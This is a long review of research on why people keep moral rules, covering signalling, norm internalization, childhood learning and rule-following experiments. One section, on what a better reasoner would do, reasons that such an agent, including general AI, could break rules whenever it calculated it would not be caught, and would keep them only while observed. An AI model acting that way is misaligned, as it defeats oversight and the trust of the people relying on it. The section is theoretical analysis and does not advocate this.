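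The theory predicts that people will give more credit for good behaviour that could not have been strategic, and Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014), in *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, found that they do. Participants first chose between a generous and a mean way to split some money with someone who had no say. Only some knew that they would then play a trust game in which this choice might matter. Generous participants were trusted more if they had not known about the trust game and their choice was reliably visible. Some participants could instead describe their choice in their own words, and mean ones given this chance lied about it and then betrayed the people who trusted them.

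The envelope game may also explain sacred values. A parent who considers an offer to buy her child and then declines has done the right thing, but she has shown that she weighs such offers, like a player who looks inside the envelope before deciding. Other parents may not want to leave their children with her. Observers do judge people more harshly the longer they consider such a trade. On this account, taboos should be most common where the temptation is large but rare and giving in does great harm, as with selling a child or betraying a country. Hoffman and colleagues had no evidence that taboos follow this pattern.

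They also conclude that people who publicly refuse to consider a trade-off gain the trust, while everyone else shares the downsides of the resulting policy. They give bans on euthanasia as an example of a rule that might persist for this reason even if it makes society worse off.

### Whether people trust those who don't calculate

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues tested the theory with two experiments in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (2016). In one, participants could find out the exact cost of cooperating before they decided. In the other, they saw the cost and the experimenters timed how long they considered it. Participants who cooperated without calculating were trusted more than those who calculated first, and were in fact more trustworthy.

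Participants also calculated less when others could observe how they decided. This fits the idea that not calculating is a signal, but it makes the behaviour look less like a constraint. Someone who stops checking costs because she has an audience is still managing her reputation, and she may check them when she is alone.

Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, repeated the test on a larger scale, with 1,306 pairs in each of five experiments. In the experiment closest to the original, one member of each pair had 10 pence and could spend part of it to help the victim of a cheat. She knew that helping would cost between 0 and 10 pence, and she could check the exact cost, which was always 5 pence. Her partner then decided how much of a separate 10 pence to entrust to her. The experimenters tripled that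 amount, and she chose how much to give back.

Helpers who had not checked the cost were again more trustworthy, but the evidence that partners trusted them more was mixed. When participants could pay to punish the cheat instead, those who punished without checking were no more trustworthy than those who checked. The mixed evidence on trust is a problem for the theory, because partners' trust is supposed to compensate people who don't check for the gains they forgo by not giving in to large temptations.

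A related finding has held up less well. Hoffman and colleagues cite experiments by Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012), in which people who had to decide quickly cooperated more. Bouwmeester and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment. When they counted only people who had kept to the time limits, as the original study did, those who decided quickly contributed about 10 percentage points more, compared with 15 in the original. But people who manage to decide quickly may already differ from those who don't. Combined with an analysis that also included people who missed the limits, the results were consistent with time pressure having no effect. This removes one reason for thinking that cooperation comes naturally to people when they don't stop to think. It doesn't refute the envelope game, which is about how observers judge quick decisions and doesn't require that hurrying makes anyone kinder.

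Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett found in 2016 that participants tended to put more trust in people who refused to sacrifice one person to save several than in people who would make the sacrifice. In 2021, Everett and a much larger team asked people in 22 countries about leaders facing dilemmas in the pandemic. Participants trusted leaders less if they were willing to harm some people to save more, but trusted them more if they wanted to help everyone impartially.

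These results fit the same theory imperfectly, though they are often taken as support for it. The agent in the envelope game ignores her own possible gain, whereas someone who won't kill one person to save five ignores what other people could gain. Hoffman and colleagues themselves say that voters want a politician to consider the likely deaths before an invasion, but not the effect on her chances of re-election. By that reasoning, someone who would sacrifice one stranger to save five, and would gain nothing herself, has shown no sign of selfishness. People might still avoid her because they could be the one she sacrifices.

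### Rules that leave no room for excuses

Even if everyone can see what a person did, they may not know why. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two roommates, Alice and Bob, who each clean when they judge that it is their turn. This is efficient, because nobody has to scrub the bathroom while ill. But when Alice says she is overwhelmed with work, Bob can't tell whether it's true. If they instead agree that Alice cleans on Sundays and Bob on Thursdays, then Alice has plainly broken the agreement if she misses a Sunday.

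In their model, people first decide whether to contribute to a common task, and others then decide whether to trust them. Some people face real hardship that would make contributing wasteful. Others shirk and fake an excuse, and some of them get away with it. Forgiving everyone who seems to have an excuse makes sense only if enough of those people are reliable.

Suppose a group is worth trusting if at least half its members are reliable. Twenty people face real hardship, and 12 of them are reliable. Another 20 shirk without an excuse. If one in ten of these shirkers gets away with a false excuse, 22 people appear to have an excuse, and 12 of them, or 55 per cent, are reliable. If three in ten get away with it, the share falls to 12 out of 26, or 46 per cent, and it is safer to distrust anyone who fails to contribute. This strict rule is unfair to the 12 reliable people facing real hardship,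 and it pushes some people to contribute when they shouldn't. But it can preserve trust in conditions where trust would collapse if excuses were accepted.

Lie-Panis and colleagues expect flexible rules among family and friends and rigid ones among strangers. They also expect people to make allowances for hardships that are easy to see. Passengers often give up their seats to women late in pregnancy, for example, but rarely to women early in pregnancy, whose need may be just as great but is harder to see. The paper makes a mathematical argument and contains no new data.

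In the model, how much the common task benefits anyone makes no difference to whether either kind of rule can last, so selection need not produce good rules. People obey to show that they are reliable, and they can also show this through a display of loyalty that requires sacrifice but helps nobody. The model explains why people judge one another by rigid rules. It doesn't explain why anyone would refuse to calculate whether to obey, because everyone in it weighs what they would lose by obeying against the trust they would gain.

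### Rules for people who reason badly

In 2008, Yudkowsky suggested that people naturally underestimate their chances of getting caught, which would give inflexible rules an advantage that doesn't depend on trust. A thief can't foresee every way she might be found out, so she feels safer than she is. Suppose she values some silverware at 5 and punishment at -50. If she thinks the risk of being caught is 1 in 50, she expects to lose 1 from punishment, so she steals the silverware. If the real risk is 1 in 5, her expected loss is 10, which is more than the silverware is worth to her. Yudkowsky proposed that ancestors who felt they simply must not steal did better than those who trusted their own estimates.

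He recognised that a simpler explanation might be enough. Early humans may have been bad at predicting punishment of any kind and so developed an instinct to obey. He preferred the more complicated explanation because ethical inhibitions typically hold people back even when they think nobody is looking. A related essay, *Ethical Injunctions*, turns the idea into advice about acts a person should never commit.

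The economist Robin Hanson objected that if people underestimated the risk of being caught, evolution could have raised their estimate, which seemed much simpler than creating moral feelings. Yudkowsky called this a fair point but doubted that mutations can easily encode knowledge. People's fear of snakes, for example, is a feeling rather than an inborn belief about how dangerous snakes are. He argued that if evolution has to work through feelings anyway, a feeling that theft is wrong may be easier to produce than a feeling that an unknown witness will turn up.

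Other readers added that a general increase in the fear of punishment would handicap a person in a fight with an enemy tribe, and that she needs only a reluctance to break her own tribe's rules. A moral feeling can also vary with how badly others will react, so that murder feels worse than theft even if a murderer is less likely to be caught. These replies make Yudkowsky's suggestion plausible, but none of them is evidence that people underestimate the risk, and a critic could give an equally neat explanation of why people overestimate it.

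Byrnes similarly thinks that people evolved approval reward partly because they plan badly, but his argument doesn't depend on any particular error. People forget to plan, or can't be bothered, so they are more likely to end up with allies if they also enjoy pleasing people for its own sake. They will sometimes please people to no purpose, but without that enjoyment they would lose more through missed opportunities. Byrnes compares this to pain. People who can't feel pain are often careless with their bodies, even though they know injuries will cause them trouble later.

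Cooperation with strangers may have a different origin. Delton and colleagues argued in 2011 that people can rarely be sure they won't meet someone again. *Predictable and predictive emotions* explains that selection may therefore have favoured cooperating even when an encounter appears to be the only one. Suppose cooperating means losing 1 if two people never meet again, but gaining a relationship worth 10 if they do. Cooperating is worthwhile whenever the chance of meeting again exceeds 1 in 11, so a person who is 85 per cent sure she will never see a stranger again should still cooperate. A rule that people seem to keep at a loss may therefore benefit them on average, even though it sometimes leaves them worse off.

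### Rules for choosing sides

The psychologists Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban start from the bystanders to a quarrel rather than the people in it. Suppose two villagers are fighting and ten others have to decide whom to support. If each supports a friend or relative, the village may split into two equal camps and the fight will get worse. If all of them support the stronger man, the fight will end quickly, but he will learn that he can take whatever he likes. DeScioli and Kurzban think moral rules provide a third option. If everyone sides against whoever broke a known rule, all ten end up on the same side without always favouring the same man.

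This only works if the bystanders reach the same verdict separately. They can usually agree on whether a man took another's goat, but they may disagree about whether taking it did more good than harm. The theory could therefore explain why so many moral rules forbid kinds of acts and leave little room for weighing results. It also implies that a rule's content may matter less than everybody knowing it, so a village could coordinate on a rule that benefits nobody. Lie-Panis and colleagues accept coordination among bystanders as one of several explanations compatible with their own.

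The side-taking theory mainly explains why people condemn others. Under this theory, a person has a strong reason not to break a rule in public, because the whole village would turn against her. The theory doesn't by itself explain why she would keep the rule when nobody could find out. For that, she would also have to have come to care about the rule or, as Yudkowsky suggests, misjudge the risk of being caught.

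### What a better reasoner would do

These explanations make different predictions about an agent that reasons much better than people do. If people keep rules because they misjudge risks or plan badly, a better reasoner has no use for the rules, because it could estimate the chance of getting caught and break a rule only when that was safe. Byrnes says he doesn't expect his explanation to apply to AI with fully general abilities. A person who became cleverer wouldn't necessarily stop feeling guilty, since her guilt doesn't depend on her having worked out what it is for. But selection, or further learning from results, would no longer favour the guilt and might gradually remove it.

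On Delton's account, whether an agent cooperates with a stranger depends more on its information than on its reasoning. Even a brilliant agent would cooperate if it couldn't tell whether they would meet again, while an agent of ordinary intelligence that could reliably tell would not cooperate with strangers it would never see again. A better reasoner would see the advantage of obeying rigid rules against excuses and rules for choosing sides, as long as others could observe it and kept judging by those rules. It would have no such reason to obey them in secret.

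Only the envelope game predicts that a better reasoner would keep refusing to calculate. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* points out that many models of cooperation have players copy whoever is successful, which makes sense only if the players don't understand the game. In the envelope game, an agent that understood the game perfectly, and knew that its partner would leave if it looked at the cost of cooperating, would still do best not to look. It would no longer have that reason not to look if it could calculate too quickly for the partner to notice, or if it didn't need the partner.

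## How rewarded and punished norms come to be valued for themselves

A small child may stop hitting her brother only because her father scolds her for it. If she still refuses to hit him years later, when nobody would find out, she has probably internalized the rule. *Internalization* means coming to value a norm for its own sake after first keeping it for reward or out of fear. The need for trust may explain why people who internalize norms do well, but it doesn't explain how scolding leads a child to value the rule. It is also unclear why natural selection would favor children whose desires other people can reshape, since a child might do better by obeying when it suits her and only pretending to obey the rest of the time.

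### Costly norms that spread with useful ones

Human culture changed much faster than genes could, so people's inborn wants fit their surroundings less and less. Gintis (2003) argues in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism* that this gave an advantage to children who could take on new wants from their elders, such as a wish to keep clean or to plan ahead. Children without this capacity could have copied the same habits, but they wouldn't have wanted to.

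Children who can absorb useful norms will also absorb some that cost them more than they gain. Gintis's model of this process has five main quantities:

- *t* is the extra fitness that a useful norm, such as cleanliness, gives the person who keeps it.
- *u* is the fitness cost of a gene that makes internalization possible.
- *s* is the fitness cost of a second norm, which affects the whole group but harms the person who keeps it.
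- γ (gamma) is the strength of teaching by people other than parents, through schools, rituals and gossip.
- α (alpha) is the strength of people's tendency to copy whoever is doing better.

Once the gene is common, it survives if the useful norm more than offsets the gene's harm to fitness. Becoming common is harder because a rare carrier usually has children with someone who lacks both the gene and the norm, so many of the children do not acquire both. In the basic model, the gene spreads from rarity only if carriers who keep the useful norm have more than twice the fitness of everyone else. The requirement is weaker if carriers tend to marry one another or if parents favour the useful norm when they teach their children.

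Suppose that nearly everyone has the gene and keeps a norm that leaves them with 10 per cent fewer children (*s* = 0.1). The share of people who ignore the norm then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.1), or about 1.11, each generation. But if outside teaching wins over 30 per cent of them (γ = 0.3), the factor falls to 1.11 × 0.7, or about 0.78, and their share shrinks. The norm therefore lasts if γ is greater than *s*. Copying successful people makes this harder, because they tend to be the ones who ignore the norm. With copying, the norm lasts only if α is below (γ − *s*)/(1 − γ), which is about 0.29 in this example.

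This calculation does not require the costly norm to benefit anyone. Gintis therefore simulated 256 groups of 100 people, each group with its own norm, and some norms harmed the group. Groups with helpful norms grew faster. By the end, more than 85 per cent of people kept a costly norm, up from about 10 per cent, and no group with a harmful norm survived. The average strength of copying successful people also fell from 25 to 9 per cent, because this copying helped individuals but hurt their groups.

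One objection to this explanation is that a gene could let people reject norms that harm them and keep useful ones. Gintis replies that people can't easily tell the two apart. They often believe that immoral acts cause disease just as dirt does, and a child can't test everything she learns. Even if a gene made people reject one harmful norm, he expects that others would replace it.

Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman (2021), in *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize*, find this hard to believe of norms that obviously disadvantage the people who follow them, such as going to war or passing up a chance to steal. They think people copy others mainly when they have too little information to choose for themselves. Gintis's reply works better for norms that are usually advantageous anyway. Telling the truth mostly benefits the speaker, so going from usually telling the truth to always telling it is a small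 change. Gintis accepts that a norm will erode if following it is a very large disadvantage, and gives the example of the principle that people should contribute according to their ability and take according to their needs.

### Norms backed by punishment

Internalization in Gintis's model is close to blind copying. In Gavrilets and Richerson (2017), *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, people weigh a norm against their own interests. Each person decides whether to contribute to a group effort and whether to punish those who don't. Lozano, Gavrilets and Sánchez (2020), in *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies*, restate the part of the model that concerns contributing. Leaving out a term for social rank that they add, a person values an action at

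(1 − η) · π + η · *v* · *x*

Here π is her expected material payoff, *x* is 1 if she contributes and 0 if she doesn't, and *v* is the value that the norm places on contributing. The inherited trait η (eta) measures how far she internalizes norms. At 0 she cares only about her payoff, and at 1 she cares only about the norm.

If contributing costs her *c* overall, she will do it when η*v* is greater than (1 − η)*c*. When *c* and *v* both equal 1, η must be above 0.5. But if others punish people who don't contribute, she avoids a penalty by contributing. If this reduces her overall cost to 0.25, an η just above 0.2 is enough. A modest conscience can therefore keep people cooperating when avoiding punishment offsets most of the cost of contributing.

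Gavrilets and Richerson's simulations began with people who barely internalized norms. Groups that achieved more together were more likely to survive and multiply. Internalization evolved under a wide range of conditions, and it evolved much more easily when the norm called for punishing free riders. A norm that only called for contributing had little effect. Most people ended up with an intermediate degree of internalization (η), though some simulations also produced a few people who ignored norms completely and a few who would make extreme sacrifices for the group.

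A high enough cost can outweigh an intermediate η, as with the degree of morality κ in Alger and Weibull's model. Someone with an η of 0.3 and a *v* of 1 will stop contributing once the cost exceeds about 0.43. Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez (2024), in *Modelling social norms*, likewise say that breaking an internalized norm can cause discomfort even when it is profitable, but that people may disregard such norms when the cost of keeping them is high.

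Kido and Takezawa (2024), in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, ran the model again with 121 combinations of values for contributing and punishing. When punishing carried most of the value, η typically settled between 0.2 and 0.4, and more than 80 per cent of people contributed. When contributing had the highest possible value and punishing had half that, only about 3 per cent of people contributed.

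People who internalize a norm of contributing give something up every time they contribute, and free riders share the benefit. People who internalize a norm of punishing give something up only when someone breaks the rule, and the threat of punishment also deters neighbours who have no conscience. Gintis calculates that if cooperating lowers a person's payoff by 1, a tenth of the group shirks and half the group punishes, each punisher has to inflict only about 0.2 in punishment to deter shirking.

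However, people cannot punish acts that nobody sees. Odouard and colleagues simulated groups in which about half of all acts went unobserved and people knew how likely their acts were to be seen. Selection produced some people who internalized whatever most of their group did, whether cooperating or cheating, and kept doing it when unobserved. On average, they never made up more than about a third of the population, and they had the most effect when they made up only about 10 per cent. In most of the conditions where their presence mattered, it at least doubled cooperation beyond the level that random errors would produce, mainly because everyone else cooperated more. In one version of the simulation, they often started a recovery after cooperation had collapsed.

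Large differences in rank can also keep people from internalizing a norm. Lozano and colleagues added fights over the proceeds of group work, which the higher-ranked person won 90 per cent of the time. When winners could rise without limit, about half the population worked, the other half took what the workers produced, and hardly anyone internalized the norm. Internalization became common only when the researchers limited how far apart ranks could be.

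Other theories give force a larger role in the origin of norms. *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* (Cofnas, 2020) builds on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's view that majority coalitions imposed rules on early human groups, and that generations of enforcement favoured people with a conscience. Cofnas thinks such coalitions could impose almost any rule, but that rules against strong natural impulses are less stable because more people resist them.

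### Children and forbidden toys

All these models assume that people can internalize norms, but none explains how this happens in a child's mind. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* notes that the model of Gavrilets and Richerson assumes people can learn norms through reinforcement. Psychologists have studied this learning directly, and their best-known experiments suggest that stronger pressure to follow a norm can lead people to value it less.

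In 1963 Elliot Aronson and J. Merrill Carlsmith asked 22 nursery-school children to rank some toys. The experimenter then forbade each child to play with her second favourite and left the room for ten minutes. Each child had two such sessions, some weeks apart. In one, the experimenter said he would be annoyed if she touched the toy. In the other, he said he would be very angry and would take all his toys away. No child touched the forbidden toy in either session. But after the mild threat, eight children liked the toy less than before and four liked it more. After the severe threat, none liked it less and 14 liked it more.

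In 1965, Jonathan Freedman tested whether the effect would last. He forbade primary-school boys to play with an expensive robot, using either a mild or a severe threat. Several weeks later, a different adult brought them back to the room and let them play with anything in it. About a third of the boys who had resisted the robot under a mild threat now played with it, compared with at least two-thirds of those who had resisted under a severe threat. When the experimenter had stayed in the room during the original test, the strength of the threat made little difference.

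A boy who faces a severe threat knows why he is leaving the robot alone, and once the threat is gone he has no reason to avoid it. If the threat is mild, he may need another explanation for his restraint and decide that he doesn't much want the robot. Aronson and Carlsmith attributed this to *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of acting against one's own wishes without a good reason. Others think that children infer what they want from what they see themselves do. Both explanations predict that his restraint will last, because his new opinion of the robot doesn't depend on whether anyone is watching. Under either explanation, the threat must still be strong enough to stop him from playing with the robot.

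The experiments had only about 20 children in each condition, and a child who comes to dislike a robot has not necessarily come to value a rule. A 1973 finding by Mark Lepper comes closer to morality. Children who had resisted a toy under a mild threat were later less likely to cheat in a different game than children who had resisted under a severe threat. However, there seems to be no large modern replication of the toy experiments, and the evidence for dissonance theory itself has weakened. In 2024 a team from 39 laboratories reported an experiment in which nearly 5,000 students wrote essays against their own views. Dissonance theory predicts that students who felt free to refuse would change their minds more than students who had little choice, but they did not.

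Rewards can backfire in a similar way. In 1973 Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied 51 nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a "Good Player" certificate for drawing, surprised others with the same certificate afterwards, and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later, when no certificates were on offer, the children who had been promised one spent about 9 per cent of their free time drawing, compared with about 18 per cent for the surprised children and 17 per cent for those who got nothing.

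This finding has a better replication record. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 experiments in 1999 and found that expected, tangible rewards generally reduced people's interest in activities they already enjoyed, while praise tended to increase it. Judy Cameron and her colleagues had concluded from much of the same evidence that the harm occurred only under narrow conditions. Most of these experiments rewarded people for puzzles and drawing, which are fun, whereas following moral rules often isn't. But Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported in 2008 that 20-month-olds who had received a toy for helping an adult later helped less than those who had received praise or nothing.

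### Willing compliance and early protest

In a 1995 study by Grazyna Kochanska and Nazan Aksan, 103 mothers told their two- and three-year-old children to tidy up some toys and to leave other, more attractive ones alone. Some children obeyed only as long as their mothers kept reminding them. Others seemed to adopt the task as their own, which Kochanska calls committed compliance. One of these children might reach towards the shelf, tell herself "no, no" and turn away. Children who showed committed compliance were more likely to leave the forbidden toys alone after their mothers had gone.

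Kochanska and her colleagues found similar links when they followed 108 children from about age one to age four. Young children also complied willingly much more easily with a prohibition than with an instruction to keep doing a dull task. That may be encouraging for anyone interested in constraints, since most constraints are prohibitions. Willing compliance was more common where mother and child enjoyed each other's company, and less common where mothers relied on force. But these studies only observed families, so they can't establish that gentler parenting caused the compliance. An easy-going child could make her mother gentler and also be better at resisting toys. Most of the families were also American and fairly well off.

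Children soon apply rules to other people too. Hannes Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello showed two- and three-year-olds how to play a simple game, and then a puppet joined in and made a wrong move. In a comparison condition, the puppet made the same movement when it wasn't a mistake. Children of both ages objected or tried to teach the puppet more often when the move broke a rule, and the three-year-olds did so more explicitly. The mistake did not harm the children, and nobody had offered them a reward for correcting it.

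Odouard and colleagues cite research by Schmidt and others, who call young children "promiscuous normativists" because they readily treat an action they have merely seen as the way things ought to be done. In 2022 Patricia Kanngiesser and her colleagues reported that children aged five to eight in eight societies intervened when another child broke the rules of a game, though how they did so varied. Intervening doesn't prove that a child has internalized a rule, since she may enforce it on others and break it herself. But it suggests that children expect rules and need little punishment to notice them. And because children correct one another, each child has many more people to correct her than her parents alone.

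### When the act itself feels bad

Repeated punishment can also change behaviour without any reasoning about rules. A *model-based* learner predicts what each act would lead to and chooses accordingly. A *model-free* learner stores a single value for each act, based on how it has turned out before, and uses these values to choose without predicting the consequences.

Suppose a child enjoys grabbing other children's toys, which is worth 2 to her, but each grab earns a scolding worth −10. The outcome is −8 in total. A model-free learner adjusts her stored value *Q* after each experience with outcome *r*:

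new *Q* = old *Q* + 0.5 × (*r* − old *Q*)

The 0.5 is a learning rate, and means that she moves halfway from her old value to the latest outcome. If she starts at 0, three scoldings take the stored value to −4, then −6, then −7. Suppose that all scolding then stops. As long as she avoids grabbing, she has no new experience to learn from, so the value stays at −7. But if she grabs a toy anyway, perhaps on a dare, she discovers that it is now pleasant:

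| Grabs after the scolding stops | Stored value if she feels no guilt | Stored value if guilt costs her 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −7 | −7 |
| One | −2.5 | −5 |
| Two | −0.25 | −4 |
| Three | 0.875 | −3.5 |

Without guilt, the value of grabbing becomes positive after three grabs, and the child has a reason to continue. If grabbing also makes her feel guilty, each grab is worth 2 − 5 = −3, and the value approaches −3 without becoming positive. Protests from other children or an inborn approval reward could also keep the value negative. A model-based child would work out that grabbing was worth 2 as soon as she learned that the scolding had stopped, with no gradual unlearning.

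Avoidance can preserve a lesson long after the punishment stops. In experiments in the early 1950s, Richard Solomon and his colleagues taught dogs to jump over a barrier to escape a severe shock. After the shocks stopped, the dogs kept jumping for hundreds of trials, so they never discovered that staying put was safe. Fears that have faded can also return later or in a new place, which the simple formula doesn't capture.

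In 2013 Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett separately used this distinction to explain some puzzling moral judgements. Many people think it is wrong to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others, but acceptable to divert the trolley with a switch so that it kills one person instead. Cushman suggests that pushing someone has a bad stored value because it has usually led to harm and blame, whereas few people have learned to associate railway switches with either. Thinking about consequences favours saving the five in both cases, but in the first case the bad value of pushing counts against it. His account also fits the discomfort people feel about firing a fake gun at someone, even though they know it will do no harm. Crockett adds a third, more reflexive system that holds people back from acts they associate with something unpleasant.

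Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, tested how people learn to spare a stranger pain. Participants chose between two pictures. Each picture usually led to one coloured zone, but about 30 per cent of the time it led to the other. A second choice inside the zone then produced an electric shock or no shock. The shocks were for the participant in some rounds and for the stranger in others.

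The two ways of learning lead to different behaviour when a participant's first choice takes her to the unexpected zone and a shock follows. A model-based learner realises that her choice normally leads elsewhere, so she repeats it. A model-free learner moves away from that choice because a shock followed it.

The 36 people in the analysis made 9,792 choices and used a mixture of model-free and model-based learning. On a scale from 0 for model-free to 1 for model-based, they averaged 0.55 when the shocks were for themselves and 0.45 when they were for the stranger. The difference arose mainly because they were quicker to abandon a choice after it had hurt the stranger. Inattention would not explain that pattern well. Lockwood and colleagues suggest that a lifetime of such learning might remove harmful acts from the options a person considers. If so, model-free learning could produce something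 close to a constraint.

The evidence for that further step is thin. In an exploratory analysis, people who more firmly rejected harming one person to help others tended to be more model-free when the stranger was at risk, with a correlation of 0.37. But model-free learning was not reliably related to how much people judged acts by how unpleasant they would be to perform, a link we would expect from Cushman's account. Participants also learned about pictures over a few hours, which is different from growing up with a rule.

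The forbidden-toy experiments are also hard to explain with stored values. A harsher punishment should produce a worse stored value and make children hold back for longer, but the severe threat had the opposite effect. The two results may be compatible, because the children never touched the toy and so were never punished. They could only imagine the punishment, as a model-based learner would, and it made sense to stop worrying once a new adult said they could play with anything.

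### Punishment and praise as messages

A child can also treat a scolding as information about what her father wants. Mark Ho and colleagues reported in 2019 that adults use rewards and punishments to communicate what they want when they teach. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal while staying on a path. Many praised correct moves so generously that a dog that only wanted praise could have kept collecting it forever by going in circles. Such praise is a poor incentive, but it makes sense if the teacher assumes that the dog will work out what she means.

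A learner who works out the message behind praise and scolding has no reason to abandon it just because they stop. If a father no longer scolds his ten-year-old for hitting, she doesn't conclude that he now approves of it. The message may also generalise better, because she can apply what she thinks he wants to situations where he has never praised or scolded her. But she still needs a reason to care about his wishes, and she might reject the lesson if she stopped respecting him or decided that he had never meant it. If people learn values this way, those values should survive the end of enforcement more easily than a loss of trust in the teacher.

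The philosopher Shaun Nichols has studied how people work out the exact content of a rule from a few examples. Suppose children hear about four violations, all of which involve someone dropping litter. The rule might forbid only dropping litter, or it might also forbid walking past litter that someone else has dropped. If the wider rule were correct and half of all violations involved walking past, the chance that all four examples would involve dropping would be (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. Under the narrow rule, that chance would be 1. If both rules seemed equally likely beforehand, the examples therefore favour the narrow rule by 16 to 1.

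In experiments that Nichols and several colleagues published in 2016, adults inferred the scope of unfamiliar rules from examples. When all the examples were of people doing something, participants tended to think the rule covered only what a person does herself. They inferred a wider rule when they saw examples of people letting something happen. In *Rational Rules* (2021), Nichols argues that this kind of inference helps explain why so many moral rules cover only a person's own actions. Parents constantly tell children not to hit, but rarely blame them for failing to stop other children from hitting. A child could reasonably infer that she must not hit, rather than that she should minimise the amount of hitting in the world.

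On this account, a rule should last until someone finds evidence that she has misunderstood it, and it could then change quickly. Learning that her society allows boxing might make a child revise her rule against hitting at once, without repeated pleasant experiences of hitting. But a person can infer a rule without valuing it, as when a visitor works out a country's table manners and has no wish to follow them. Nichols's experiments help explain why people's rules take the form of constraints, but the motive for keeping them must come from something else, such as guilt, affection or a habit of avoiding the act. *How we learn social norms* proposes that a new norm might join a person's existing values, become part of her sense of what most people do, or be stored as a default for situations where she is unsure. A norm that she keeps because most people do should weaken as soon as most people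 stop.

### When following a rule turns out badly

People also learn from experience how much to rely on rules in general. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2026) gave people realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one choice and weighing costs against benefits favoured the other, and showed them the outcome of each decision. In four experiments with 2,328 participants, people shifted over 13 dilemmas towards whichever approach had led to better results. An earlier version of the work, *Metacognitive Learning from Consequences of Past Choices Shapes Moral Decision-Making* (2024), concludes that differences in people's morality may be more malleable than researchers had thought.

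This is a problem for the idea that rules become permanent once people have internalized them. If following rules is a strategy that people keep because it works, they may abandon it when it stops working. *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning* points out that people could learn this strategy in either of the two ways described above. Someone who has attached a high stored value to following rules would give up the strategy gradually, after several bad results, while someone who predicts the results of each approach could give it up as soon as she understood that circumstances had changed.

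However, participants in these experiments were choosing between two morally defensible options and had little to gain personally. A person who becomes more willing to break a promise to save a life has not necessarily become more willing to break one for money. The experiments also provided clear feedback, which daily life seldom does. Someone who always refuses to lie sees the results of honesty but not what lying would have achieved, which may be partly why she keeps the rule for decades. A nurse or diplomat who regularly sees honesty do harm could learn to make exceptions.

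## Whether people keep rules for their own sake or for what they gain

A shopkeeper who has never overcharged a customer may care about honesty for its own sake. She may instead have worked out that a good reputation earns her more than cheating would, or she may have given correct change so many times that cheating no longer occurs to her. Her everyday behavior would look the same in all three cases, so researchers change the circumstances. They remove the audience, raise the stakes, offer money or supply an excuse, and see whether people still keep the rule.

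| What changes | If the rule is an end in itself | If the rule is a strategy | If the rule is a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is watching | She keeps it | She breaks it | She keeps it while the situation feels familiar |
| Breaking it would bring more | She keeps it, or gives way only to a very large gain | She breaks it once the gain exceeds the risk | She keeps it until the sum makes her stop and think |
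| Someone offers money to drop it | She refuses and may take offence | She names a price | She has no ready response and starts to consider it |
| A good excuse appears | She checks whether the excuse is true | She uses it | She may not notice it |

The habit explanation is easy to overlook because people usually ask what a rule-keeper wants, and someone acting from habit may not want anything in particular. Lawyers and philosophers have described something similar. Hoeft et al. (2025) suggest that when little is at stake, a legal norm simplifies a decision instead of adding one more consideration to it, because a person can follow the norm without weighing every reason for and against the act. They draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who thought that people without legal norms might do all of that weighing, much as economists imagine.

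None of these tests is decisive by itself. People can value a rule for its own sake but give it limited weight, so someone who takes an enormous bribe may still have cared about the rule. And in the envelope game, a good strategist refuses to look at what she could gain by defecting, which makes her hard to distinguish from someone acting on principle.

### Obeying a pointless rule

Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, tried to remove every ordinary reason for obeying a rule. Participants moved a circle across a screen by clicking a button. Each started with money worth one dollar and lost a twentieth of it every second, so they earned most by hurrying. The circle stopped at a red traffic light. The instructions stated that the rule was to wait for green, but made it clear that participants could go at any time. No one would punish them for going, their choice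 affected nobody else, and the experimenters could not identify them.

Of 4,970 people who did this task, 70 per cent waited. Another 2,762 first answered questions about how much they would earn by waiting and by going, and 58 per cent of them waited. Those who waited gave up roughly half of what they could have earned. In a version without the traffic light, where the rule was to stay in a grey area until a cross disappeared, 60 per cent obeyed, so the habits of drivers and pedestrians can't explain much of the result.

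The drop from 70 to 58 per cent suggests that about one person in eight waited only because they hadn't considered the cost. But most people who had just worked out the cost still waited, and they can't all have been obeying without thinking.

Many of them were going along with what they thought others did or approved of. In a further experiment, participants said whether they would obey the rule, given how many other people did. When at most a fifth of the others obeyed, 28.5 per cent said they would too, compared with 56 per cent when more than four-fifths did. Among participants who watched six others jump the light, 55 per cent waited, compared with 77 per cent of those who watched nobody. Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025), in *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following*, likewise report that seeing others break rules makes people more likely to break them.

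About 23 per cent of people obeyed regardless of what others did. Gächter and colleagues treat this as a minimum estimate of how many people respect the rule for its own sake, since they had removed other motives for obeying. However, one motive remained, because the rule came from the experimenter and some participants may have only wanted to do as a researcher asked. Gächter and colleagues accept this and reply that a rule is by nature a demand from someone. That is a fair defence for a study of obedience, but it is less helpful here, because a person who obeys to please a researcher wants approval and may not care about the rule at all.

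In the University of Amsterdam's *Why we follow rules even when no one's watching* (2025), Molleman interprets the findings to mean that people sincerely believe in the legitimacy of rules and want to live up to what others expect. The data support the claim about expectations well. It is harder to accept that people believed in the legitimacy of a rule that served no purpose, unless they extend their respect for rules in general to any rule stated with confidence.

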